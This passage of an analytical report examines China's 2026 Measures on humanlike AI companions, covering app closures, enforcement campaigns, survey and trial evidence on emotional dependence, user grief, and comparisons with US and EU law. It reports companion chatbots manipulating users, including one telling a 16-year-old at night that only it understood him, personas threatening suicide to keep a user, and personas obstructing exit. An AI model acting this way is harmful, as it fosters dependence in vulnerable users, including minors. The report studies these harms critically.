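ByteDance's notice attributed the closure to "product function adjustments", not to the Measures. The employee called the Measures the direct cause, saying the demands were extremely high and the risk too great. This is one unnamed person's account, and neither Doubao nor Qwen answered the newspaper's questions.

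The timing supports the employee's account, because two competitors both chose the day the rules took effect. Poor revenue might lead one company to drop a feature at any time, but it doesn't explain the shared date. Alibaba also used the regulators' term, "humanlike interactive", in its notice to describe the personas it closed first.

Some changes may have started earlier. A user called Wu Han told China Newsweek that her "gentle older sister" persona turned cold in April 2026, the month regulators issued the Measures, and refused to hug her because she was too young. She guessed the platform had begun to adjust its characters, though a change of model could have had the same effect.

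The rules almost certainly caused the July closures. These companies closed their personas instead of paying to make them comply because revenue was weak. With stronger revenue, they would probably have responded to the Measures by adding identity checks and offering fewer characters. MiniMax, which depends far more on companions, faced the same rules and stayed in the market.

### The companies that stayed

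MiniMax told 刘 and colleagues that it had drawn up a compliance plan and expected no major change to its business. According to Ma and Zhang, it kept Xingye open and continued to remove personas that broke the rules, including some that promoted sports betting.

ByteDance stayed in the market through Maoxiang. The Next Web reports that Maoxiang's monthly users had fallen from a peak of more than 6 million to about 3.9 million by June 2026. If 1% of Doubao's users had kept a persona and moved to Maoxiang, its audience would have doubled. Many may have tried it and left, as one former Doubao user did because of its advertisements, different interface and weaker sense of immersion.

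A separate app makes compliance easier, because ByteDance can show the two-hour reminder to everyone on Maoxiang without interrupting people who use Doubao for spreadsheets. A separate app doesn't guarantee compliance, as Maoxiang's largely optional age checks show.

Smaller apps also changed their products. Besides adding its age check, Zhumengdao announced stricter content review, better labels on AI-made content and more protection for minors on 13 July. According to Sixth Tone, several other apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and started checking identity documents. China Newsweek found that small companies were reviewing their characters again and that some characters could no longer reply because their old conversations contained too much sensitive material.

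The rules threaten some of these businesses more than others. An executive at a large technology company told 刘 and colleagues that a few companion products had targeted girls in the second year of junior secondary school in small cities. The girls used them for two or three hours at a time and paid readily. Article 14 now makes it illegal to offer romantic versions to girls that age, so a company that complies loses its best customers.

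Tian Feng, the head of an AI research institute, expects three kinds of business to do well: licensed companionship for groups such as older people, separate companion apps, and task agents for companies. He told 林 and colleagues that small companies will disappear if they can't pass a safety assessment or if they rely on suggestive content. His prediction about licensed companionship is speculation, since the Measures don't create any licences.

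Companies were still releasing new products. Two days before the deadline, the games company miHoYo released an AI companion on the games platform Steam. The character is a Shanghai piano student who reads letters and writes back. The Next Web reports more than 100,000 downloads within a day.

### Developers who turned abroad

After studying several companion companies for about six months, the same executive had concluded that a developer should sell only tools in China and companionship only abroad. The companionship business would then not be covered by the Measures.

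Foreign customers also pay more. The Volcano Engine employee said Europe and America accounted for about 60 percent of the sector's transaction value, and Latin America, Southeast Asia and India together for about 30 percent. PolyBuzz offers foreign users more than 20 million characters. A developer at FlowGPT, another company in the sector, said its companion app Emochi had overtaken MiniMax's equivalent product. The developer also said the sexual and violent content common in the sector was impossible in China.

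刘 and colleagues found many small companies in Guangzhou that release the same product under several names to see which one sells. Former employees of live-streaming companies founded many of these companies. By one estimate in the article, an app with 100,000 daily users makes several million yuan a year in profit. The failed founder's results were far worse, but that founder had 100,000 monthly users, which usually means far fewer each day.

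Developers had begun going abroad before the Measures. PolyBuzz had its breakthrough in 2025, before the CAC published the draft, and China's older rules already banned pornography. The new rules gave developers another reason to go, but they don't cover foreign users, who have only the protection their own countries provide.

### Enforcement before the rules applied

Regulators had acted against companion apps for years under other laws, mostly over sexual content. Glow, MiniMax's first companion app, disappeared from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic material. Its product manager told Chinese media that 80 percent of users had suggestive or explicit chats with their personas. In June 2025 the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, another companion app, over vulgar content that harmed minors.

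On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, which would also check whether large models were registered and had proper safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MoMood suspended its whole service on 21 May to comply with the rules and was running again by mid-July. On 28 May the internet office of Yuhang District in Hangzhou told the Southern Metropolis Daily that, after reading the paper's tests, it had pressed EchoMe to leave the app stores and fix its faults. EchoMe's manager promised a version with real-name checks for adults, but the app had not returned by 21 July.

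Shanghai, where the operators of Xingye and Zhumengdao are based, published the largest figures. MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) reports that the city's regulator had 17 large platforms review their own content. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) gives comparable figures for a similar campaign a year earlier.

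| Shanghai | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late April to early June | 13 May to 26 June |
| Items of content removed or blocked | More than 820,000 | More than 4.87 million |
| Accounts | More than 1,400 penalised | More than 18,000 closed |
| Personas taken down | About 2,700 | More than 14,000 |

Platforms took down about five times as many personas as they did over a period of similar length in 2025. Tian Feng reads the 14,000 removals as proof that platforms can't control this content by themselves. The number alone doesn't prove that, because Shanghai did not publish how many personas the platforms had in total. The removals also weren't limited to companions, since the violations Ma and Zhang list include posing as official bodies and collecting personal data without permission. All of the removals happened before the Measures took effect.

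### Enforcement since 15 July

On 20 July the CAC announced another four-month campaign, this time to protect minors online. Its long list of targets includes AI software that creates characters with harmful personas and produces suggestive or vulgar content, along with dangerous breath-holding challenges and the sale of e-cigarettes. The Southern Metropolis Daily linked the item on AI software to its own tests of companion apps, and added that consumer associations in several places had called for better standards.

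The second phase of the campaign matters more for companion apps. Officials are to check how apps verify users who enter or leave minor mode, and whether the mode contains harmful content or features that encourage addiction, such as tipping and voting. They are also to inspect the minors' sections of app stores and the chat functions on children's smartwatches. Inspectors who follow this list would find many of the faults that reporters found in July and August. The notice relies on separate rules that classify content harmful to minors, and it doesn't mention the Measures.

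In early September the CAC reported on the second phase of its campaign against AI misuse, aimed at false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

No fine, suspension or other penalty under the Measures is publicly known from August to early December 2026. Some penalties may have gone unreported, because a provincial office can warn a company without announcing it. The Alien Chat judgment of 3 December rested on criminal law, not the Measures. No provider's safety assessment from this period has become public either, but companies need not publish them.

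### Withdrawal or displacement

The Measures may have succeeded despite the lack of penalties. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told Associated Press that China has a tradition of paternalistic rules meant to prevent problems before they arise. By that standard the regulators did well. Although no fine was published, the largest chatbots stopped letting people create a virtual lover in a few minutes without the safeguards in the Measures, and several smaller apps began to check identities.

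The Measures were supposed to make AI companionship safer, but withdrawal made it unavailable on these platforms even to adults who were using it lawfully. The companies that left were the ones best able to pay for crisis reviewers and good age checks, so the result can't fully satisfy a regulator that wanted responsible providers.

Just Security warns that if users move to smaller apps that delay compliance, regulators will again learn of harm only after it has happened. Some evidence supports this. Users did move, and after the rules took effect, reporters found sexualised characters on Miaowu, one of the apps still available. Nobody has published how many people moved, which apps they chose or how many stopped using such apps.

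Moving to a companion app does not in itself reduce a user's protection. A woman who leaves Doubao for an app that asks for an emergency contact, reminds her of the time and lets her leave when she says good night is better protected than before. The danger is apps that have added an identity form and changed little else. These apps matter more now that the big chatbots have withdrawn, so regulators should next inspect them and publish the results, starting with those that newspapers have already named.

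## Evidence on dependence before and after the rules

Chinese reports on overreliance often count two habits together. One is emotional dependence, in which a person relies on an AI service for comfort and finds it hard to use it less. The other is letting AI do one's thinking, such as having a chatbot write an essay. The Measures mostly concern emotional dependence, since they cover study aids and work assistants only if those also maintain an emotional relationship with the user.

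The same child can use AI for both homework and companionship. China Youth Daily interviewed a mother in Wuhan for *为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我”* (2026). Her nine-year-old daughter opened an AI app as soon as she came home from school. The girl did her homework with a mainstream chatbot and used companion apps to chat, mostly about a girl group, for more than an hour. Her mother feared that she would come to rely on AI for her homework. She also minded that the girl now told AI the things she used to tell her parents, which is the only one of the two problems that the Measures can help with.

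The evidence on the two habits is also separate. OECD's *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance* (2026) describes a study of more than 25,000 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, in which those who used generative AI for homework scored up to 20 percent lower in exams than those who did not. That page is an AI-generated summary, so the figure may be unreliable, and it is a maximum, not an average. Even a solid result of this kind would not be evidence about companion use, because a pupil who relies on a chatbot for homework may have plenty of friends.

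### The survey of 8,563 pupils

Most Chinese accounts of children's dependence on AI rely on one survey. Sun Hongyan's team at the China Youth and Children Research Center questioned 8,563 primary and secondary pupils between June and August 2025. The pupils came from seven regions, including Beijing and Guangdong, according to Zou (2026), in *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds*. The fullest figures are in two newspaper reports, China Youth Daily's *当AI偷走孩子的心，家校如何补位* (2026) and the People's Daily's *孩子“只想和AI聊天，不想和真人聊天”，如何引导？* (2026). The figure on thinking comes from Just Security.

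| What the pupils reported | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI | 61.7% | All pupils |
| Use it to help with homework | 71.0% | Almost certainly AI users |
| Use it to chat or confide | 35.2% | Probably AI users |
| Turn to AI, not the people around them, when troubled | 46.4% | AI users |
| Want to chat only with AI, not with real people | 21.5% | Unclear |
| Tend to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves | More than 20% | Unclear |

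The last column matters because the reports are careless about it. Zou gives the 71 percent as a share of all respondents, which is impossible if only 61.7 percent have ever used AI. The figure that worried people most, the 21.5 percent who wanted to chat only with AI, is also unclear. It means about 1,840 children if it is a share of all pupils, but about 1,140, or 13 percent of the sample, if it is a share of AI users.

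The two figures of about 20 percent also measure different habits, and no published data show how many children have both. It would therefore be wrong to add the figures and say that 40 percent of children are "dependent on AI," or to assume that both figures describe the same children.

More than 24 percent of primary pupils agreed that they wanted to chat only with AI, the highest share of any group, but wanting this isn't the same as depending on AI. A ten-year-old might agree just after quarrelling with her best friend, and primary pupils are also the most likely to answer loosely. A better question would be whether a child has tried to stop and failed, or how she feels when the app is down. An American survey of children aged 9 to 17 came closer with a question about how hard it would be to go without AI. Zimmermann reports in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* that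 many daily users said it would be hard.

Among pupils who got on badly with their teachers, 51.2 percent wanted to chat only with AI, nearly 30 points more than among those who got on well with them. The higher figure probably comes from very few children. The figure for pupils on good terms must have been just over 21 percent, almost exactly the overall average. If the percentages share a base, only about one pupil in a hundred can have been in the group on bad terms. It is also unclear which causes which. Children who get on badly with their teachers may turn to AI, or children who stay up late into the night with AI may become hard to teach.

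Wording can change such results a great deal. In the same summer, another institute, the China National Academy of Educational Sciences, surveyed more than 320,000 pupils in 31 provinces. The People's Daily reports that 99.7 percent of those in central and western China had come into contact with AI, and 85.6 percent had used it for homework. "Come into contact with" is much broader than "use", which may explain why the first figure is higher than one would expect for regions poorer than Beijing and Guangdong.

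Surveys of adults measure dependence even more loosely. In a China Youth Daily poll, *超七成受访大学生同AI聊天倾诉* (2026), more than 70 percent of university students regarded AI as something they could chat with, and 23 percent often chatted with it. About 53 percent gave as a reason that AI is available even in the middle of the night, 46 percent that some things are too embarrassing to tell friends, and 40 percent that AI doesn't judge them. All three reasons also apply to an ordinary chatbot without a persona. A Tencent survey cited by China Daily found 98 percent of respondents willing to try AI companionship, a share so high that the respondents were probably already keen on AI.

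The Research Center conducted its survey months before the CAC published its draft. The survey can't show whether dependence was rising then or has fallen since, but it would be a decent baseline if the center asked a similar group the same questions again.

### What the trials found

Only an experiment can separate the effects of using a chatbot from differences between the people who use one. In the best-known experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They compared the groups on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence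 on AI and problematic use.

In the revised analysis, the assigned groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The trial can't show that chatbots make people lonely, though news reports have often interpreted it that way. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, and people have more reason to open the app when they are lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

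Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included a control group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot every day for 21 days or to play word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, but those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more. Four weeks after the study, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

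That last finding is a reason for caution about claims of addiction, but the trial was small. With about 90 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, which would be a large effect for three weeks of chat.

The strongest evidence that design causes attachment comes from a British study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied how strongly a language model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to such behaviour, including jokes, simulated feelings and disclosures about "itself". They added or subtracted that direction to make five versions, from very cold to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version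 to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first seven rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference for warm versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 |
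| Helpfulness | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

People enjoyed the warm versions less as the weeks went by, but became more attached to them and wanted more companionship afterwards. They got no lasting benefit. Kirk and colleagues compare this with a known feature of addiction, in which a person keeps wanting something after the pleasure has faded.

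The effects are modest. The researchers saw the pattern of rising sadness at parting and falling enjoyment in 23 percent of participants, but that figure includes people who talked to the cold versions, so it is not the share of people whom AI companions make dependent. The warm versions led to about one additional person showing the pattern for every 23 who used them. Among people who also discussed emotional subjects, which is closer to what happens on Maoxiang, the figure was one in 11. The pattern is an early sign that the researchers defined, and it falls well short of a diagnosis.

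Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that creates the most attachment. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, which is surprising given how much Chinese users value being remembered. Four weeks of short conversations may be too little for memory to matter.

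None of these trials took place in China, and none tested a boyfriend persona that phones at bedtime.

### Why studies disagree about relief and harm

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the American app Character.AI for about a year. Those who kept using it for companionship later had less contact with people and lower well-being. Other research found relief among older people in Guangzhou and Tokyo. The studies differed in how long people used the companion, who chose to use it and what the researchers measured, which explains much of the apparent contradiction.

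In the British trial, people felt better right after a warm conversation, but the gain shrank with each session, so measuring mood on the same evening will show a benefit that measuring it at the end of the month misses. Trials also involve very little use. Twenty ten-minute conversations total three hours and 20 minutes, which some Chinese users exceeded in a single day. If harm begins only at several hours a day, no trial so far could have found it.

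The Character.AI users had also chosen the app themselves, and people whose social lives were already shrinking may have kept using it for that reason. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why the others left. Of the 439 who answered, 108, or about a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all after a year.

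A user can become less lonely and more dependent at the same time. Research summarised in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) identifies a group of "satisfied dependents", who are less lonely than other users but score higher on problematic use. A study that measures only one of these outcomes would count them as either helped or harmed, depending on which it measured.

A woman whom China Newsweek calls Cheng Lu might belong to that group. She talked to her persona for a year and a half, about everything from her health to whether to buy a bottle of water before an exam. She had grown up believing that only excellent people deserve love, and the persona told her that she deserved it without doing anything. She said this made her less sensitive about her relationships with real people, so by her account the persona did not cause the harm needed for Article 8(5) to apply.

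### Users after 15 July

Reports of grief began as soon as the companies announced the closures. A student named Yan had exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages with a virtual boyfriend on Doubao. "I really felt like I couldn't go on living," she said in The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026). If she had typed that to the persona on 15 July, it might have counted as a crisis that Article 13 requires the provider to respond to, and the provider's own decision would have caused it.

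Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) gives two longer accounts. In one, Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming, talked for more than five hours a day to a persona of Scaramouche, a video game character. She credits it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt, and the closure felt to her like a break-up. She may be the same person as Li Linlin in Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026), who is also 24 and also had two years with her companion.

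The other user, surnamed Chen, built a persona of her ex-boyfriend in November 2025 from his background, turns of phrase and voice recordings. By the closure, she and the persona had exchanged more than 35,000 messages, or nearly 150 a day. She called the chatting an addiction that made her cling harder to the past. Over time the persona became more attentive than the man had been, and she began to value it more than her real memories of him.

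Her account is the closest example in the Chinese press of what Article 8(5) describes, and her attachment continued after the closure. She joined a group that campaigned for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new persona of her ex on another platform. The new persona never felt the same, and she would gladly pay Doubao to bring back the old one.

Some people used a persona to represent someone who had died. Yang Shuming cloned her boyfriend's voice after he died in a car accident in late June. Four days after finishing the persona, she read that it would close, and she told China Newsweek that she felt she had lost him again. Her attachment to a four-day-old persona is hard to call dependence. She was recently bereaved, and the rules on inducing dependence have little to do with her grief.

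Fortune describes other users who deleted the apps in protest, uploaded their chat histories elsewhere or urged one another to telephone the authorities. A designer in Chengdu repeated a common suspicion that the government wants women to have children instead of virtual boyfriends. Nothing in the official reasons supports this suspicion, but it shows how little some users believed those reasons. Minors also lost companions. *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China*, by Siu, Osawa and Yang, describes An Xu, a lonely 15-year-old in Shanghai who had relied on a companion in Doubao for emotional support.

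Distress at losing an AI companion doesn't by itself prove dependence, since people also grieve for pets and relatives. The rules alone don't cause this distress either. Yang reports in *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media* that Chinese users had already mourned partners that changed after an update or vanished when a company switched off its servers. Reporters also look for the most affected people. Their vivid accounts cover perhaps a dozen users, while Doubao's users had made more than 8 million personas by 2024.

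### Continued reliance in the autumn

People went on confiding in AI after the personas had gone. At the end of September, People's Daily Online's *Young Chinese workers are turning to AI for emotional support* (2026) described a growing number of young professionals doing this. One, a teacher in Urumqi, had told AI everything about whether to leave her secure job, because she found it awkward to talk to colleagues and thought friends might not understand.

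China Daily returned to the subject on 5 November. Zhao Jie, the office worker who had turned to a chatbot when she was angry on the subway, admitted that she had been dependent on it for a time. Her phone was always in her hand, and she felt anxious when she couldn't reach the chatbot. Once, when her boyfriend stopped replying during an argument about a problem at work, she sent the whole argument to the chatbot. She later went back to psychological counselling. Zhang Dian, a 23-year-old doctoral student, was happy to spend more than ten hours a day with AI. He uses it as a study assistant as well as a confidant, so much of that time may reflect reliance on it for study rather than for emotional support.

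China Daily doesn't say that any of these people had a persona. Zhao's habit could have formed in the ordinary chat window, which Doubao and Qwen kept open and which the Measures may or may not cover. The closures may therefore have removed the most visible form of emotional dependence without affecting the most common one. But interviews can't establish how common dependence on ordinary chat is, and Zhao's may have begun before July.

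### The case for a managed farewell

Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, accepts that closures are unavoidable for now but objects to how companies carry them out. She told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. She argues that society doesn't recognise this kind of grief and that people can recover only once others acknowledge it.

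Chen Yu's proposal addresses the complaint that many users made. Li said she could understand the business and regulatory reasons for the shutdown, but not its bluntness. Older research on the American app Replika also supports the proposal. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study in which users reported intense loss after the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship.

Saved chats let a user reread old conversations, but moving the persona to another app lets her continue the relationship. Li wanted to continue, but this may not help the woman with 35,000 messages, who felt that her persona was holding her in the past. For children who depend heavily on AI, Sun Hongyan recommends a gradual reduction instead of a sudden ban, with parents first limiting the time and then filling the freed hours with clubs and sport. A provider could apply the same idea to adults by announcing a closure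 two months ahead and shortening the daily limit each week.

There is a little evidence that saying goodbye does no harm. At the end of the British trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their AI, and 44 percent did, although it took extra time. Of those who had used the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions, so a persona's last words should be kind. The participants had only had short chats for a month, so this proves little about people who have talked to a companion for five hours a day over two years. But a planned farewell costs a company almost nothing, and there is a case for it whether or not the closure itself was right.

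### Grading the argument for limits

The argument for limiting companions has three premises: companions cause emotional dependence, dependence harms people's real relationships, and limits reduce dependence.

The evidence for the first claim is good if "dependence" means a measurable attachment. Kirk and colleagues randomised the warmth of the AI and found that warmth increased attachment. The evidence is much weaker for dependence severe enough to disrupt a life, though clinicians do see such cases. A therapist at Beijing Anding Hospital told the People's Daily that clearly more of his teenage patients now rely too much on AI, including a 15-year-old girl whose "essential friend" turned out to be a chatbot. But hospitals see only the children who are in trouble, and their trouble may have other causes.

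The case of Li Yihang, a 16-year-old in Sichuan, shows how hard it is to separate an AI app's effects from the user's circumstances. He talked to one for more than three hours a day, and at two in the morning it told him that others didn't understand him and only it knew him best. This is a very clear example of inducement, but he also had hardly any friends before he used the app, slept badly, and said his parents were too busy to listen.

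The second premise is plausible but so far unproven, and the evidence for it is mixed. The year-long study of Character.AI users is consistent with it, but the two trials that measured social health found no harm from companions or from warmer versions. Those trials don't refute the premise, because they were short and tested use rather than dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* found dependence and relational harm together in companion chats but doesn't establish which came first.

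Almost nobody has tested the third. The closest evidence is mixed. Pop-ups helped gamblers, but China's 2019 limits on video games had no visible effect on heavy play. Users can also get around limits. Li Yihang already preferred obscure apps because the mainstream ones refused too many of his questions, and the woman who had a persona of her ex bought another within weeks.

The evidence supports limits on design, such as the bans on inducing dependence in Articles 8 and 10, more than limits on time, such as the one in Article 18. In the British trial, the colder versions produced less attachment and were just as helpful, so a company could make its product less warm without making it less useful. The trial doesn't support making AI as cold as possible, because people felt worse when they parted from the coldest version.

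The amount of evidence needed to justify a rule also depends on how much it burdens people. A reminder that users can dismiss needs very little, but taking away a companion that an adult has talked to for two years needs much more than the existing evidence provides. The Measures never required companies to take companions away from adults, so the closures are harder to defend with this evidence than the rules themselves. A lower standard is reasonable for children, because adults already make many decisions for them on less evidence than this.

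A different argument doesn't need the second premise. If a persona threatens suicide to stop a user from leaving, the company is treating her badly even if she stays on excellent terms with her friends. This argument applies to manipulation, but not to a widow who simply likes her speaker too much.

### What nobody has measured

The closures of July 2026 were a rare chance to study what happens when people lose their AI companions. Millions may have lost theirs within the same fortnight, while users of Maoxiang and Xingye kept theirs. Researchers could have measured loneliness, sleep and contact with friends in both groups in June and again in the autumn. The groups would have differed in other ways, but comparing how much each person changed would have accounted for some of those differences. No such study has appeared, and it is too late to collect the June measurements.

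Companies could still answer some questions from their records. ByteDance could count how many former persona users opened Maoxiang, how many began confiding in Doubao's ordinary chat window instead, and how many did neither. It could also check whether people log off after the two-hour reminder or dismiss it within seconds. Regulators are entitled to ask for such figures in an inspection, and researchers could analyze them without reading users' messages.

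Other gaps need new research. The trials so far have involved adults, so the evidence on how companions affect 13-year-olds comes only from surveys and interviews. No one has tested whether a 15-year-old who loses a virtual boyfriend spends that time with classmates, watching short videos or using her mother's account. China also has no measure of emotional dependence that doctors, companies and regulators all use, so a claim that dependence has fallen by half would be hard to interpret.

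## How the rules compare with American and European law

New York and California had laws on AI companions before China published its draft rules. Singer and Sheehan suggest that some similarities between these laws and the Chinese rules may reflect borrowing, because China's AI policy community follows American regulation closely and often adapts what it finds useful.

California has since gone much further for children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported the bill, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Most of the law's duties start on 1 July 2027, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Comparisons written earlier in the year, including the two discussed below, therefore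 describe American law as weaker than it will soon be.

| Law | Starts | Dependence and manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| China: the Measures | 15 July 2026 | Bans inducing dependence and manipulating emotions, for users of all ages |
| New York: General Business Law, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | No rule |
| California: SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | No rule |
| California: SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Companies must take reasonable measures against encouraging emotional reliance in under-18s |
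| Oregon: SB 1546; Washington: HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Ban certain manipulative tactics, for minors only |
| European Union: AI Act | Manipulation ban 2 February 2025; disclosure duty 2 August 2026 | Bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm, for all ages |

The American federal government has done little to regulate chatbots that act as companions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test these chatbots and how they protect children. Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. Senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bipartisan bill on children and "predatory AI chatbots", but no federal law on companion chatbots is known to have passed by early December 2026.

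### Which services and users the laws cover

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. It covers a system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general chatbot that someone confides in every night probably falls under California's law, because it can meet social needs and isn't used only for work. It is harder to decide whether the Measures cover the same chatbot, because coverage under Article 2 depends on whether the service provides sustained emotional interaction.

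EU law has no separate category for AI companions. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of any AI system meant to interact directly with people to tell them it is AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person.

The laws also differ in how often they interrupt a user. Suppose someone chats with a companion for seven hours without a break:

| | A 30-year-old | A 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
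| China | Reminder of the time spent after 2, 4 and 6 hours | The same, plus the time limits of minor mode |
| New York | Notice that it isn't human at the start and after 3 and 6 hours | The same |
| California, 2026 | Nothing, unless a reasonable person would think it was human | Reminder to take a break, and that it is AI, after 3 and 6 hours |
| California, from July 2027 | The same as in 2026 | The session ends after one hour, unless a parent has changed the setting |
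| EU | Notice that it is AI at the start, unless obvious | The same |

California's three-hour reminder applies only if the company knows that the user is a minor. Adam's Law deletes the reminder. Because the amended section has no delayed start date, the reminder would ordinarily lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before the new limits begin.

From July 2027, California's Adam's Law will limit children's time more strictly than China's Measures do. It will set default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change, while the Measures require time limits in minor mode but give no figures. Adam's Law will also turn off push notifications and long-term memory by default. With notifications off, a companion can't send a 15-year-old one asking why she has stayed away for three days, a tactic that Article 19 of the Measures doesn't cover.

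For adults, China's rules are stricter. If a user says goodbye and the persona hints that it has one more thing to say, it obstructs the user's exit and breaks Article 19. New York's law and SB 243 don't prohibit this. The EU's ban on manipulation is unlikely to apply either, because Article 5 of the AI Act requires a manipulative or deceptive technique that materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A delay of a minute and a half would hardly meet that test. European regulators would have a much stronger case against a companion that persuaded a lonely man to spend his savings on it.

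### What the American states forbid for minors

Adam's Law comes close to several Chinese bans and is often more exact. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- claiming a special understanding of the child based on their relationship;
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context;
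- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- asking for purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

California's ban on romance resembles Article 14 of the Measures. California's law doesn't mention virtual relatives, but a chatbot playing a child's mother would probably be claiming a special relationship if it told him that nobody else understood him as well. California is stricter than China on emotional support. China lets 14-year-olds confide in a virtual friend without a parent's consent, while a chatbot in California may comfort a teenager but may not encourage her to depend on that comfort.

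Oregon's and Washington's laws focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation. According to Just Security, they also restrict certain tactics with minors, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment.

The Measures require companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact in a crisis, whatever the user's age. SB 243 and New York's law instead require companies to refer the user to a crisis service. Lecher writes that under Adam's Law a company must alert parents if it detects a threat of self-harm, but when the threat is credible and imminent, the law's text lets the company either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The company must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the AI.

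The first option is available only if the notice doesn't risk serious harm to the child. That exception would help a girl whose stepfather beats her, a case that Article 13 of the Measures doesn't address.

### When the state acts and who enforces the rules

Just Security contrasts China's filings and reviews before launch with American lawsuits and penalties afterwards. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because a Chinese provider assesses its own service and doesn't have to wait for approval. From July 2027, California too will require a documented risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially changed companion that children may use. Unlike a Californian company, which keeps its assessment, a Chinese provider sends its assessment to the provincial regulator.

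California, unlike China, requires an independent auditor to examine the company's child protections every two years and certify the results under penalty of perjury. The company sends a summary to the state's attorney general and publishes a shorter one. Existing companions don't need their first audit until 1 January 2029, and a company that admits only adults doesn't need an audit.

The laws differ more in how they are enforced. In China, the internet regulators and other departments enforce the Measures. In New York, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. SB 243 lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under Adam's Law, injured children, their parents and certain public prosecutors can sue.

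The highest fine in the Measures is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000 at the exchange rate Just Security uses. That equals two days of fines at New York's maximum rate. Chinese regulators have stronger tools than fines, above all the power to order a company to stop a service. But American juries can make companies pay far more. Xin and colleagues describe two verdicts against social media companies in March 2026 in *我们还是理性人吗？*. A Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million for negligent design that harmed a young user, and a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading consumers about safety.

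In the EU, national authorities can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover for manipulation banned by the AI Act. The maximum fine is far higher than China's, but the Act's threshold of significant harm is harder to meet.

### Xin Yanyan's account of the difference

Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) gives the most developed explanation of these differences. Xin compares the Chinese draft with SB 243 and New York's law, and calls the American approach a procedural defence of individual rational choice. In Xin's account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, require disclosure that users are dealing with AI, and let users decide how to relate to it. They intervene only against extreme dangers such as suicide.

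In this account, China treats users as vulnerable people who belong to families and social networks. Companies must therefore build social values into their products, for example by not designing them to replace human contact. When a user is in danger, companies must involve people from the user's real life.

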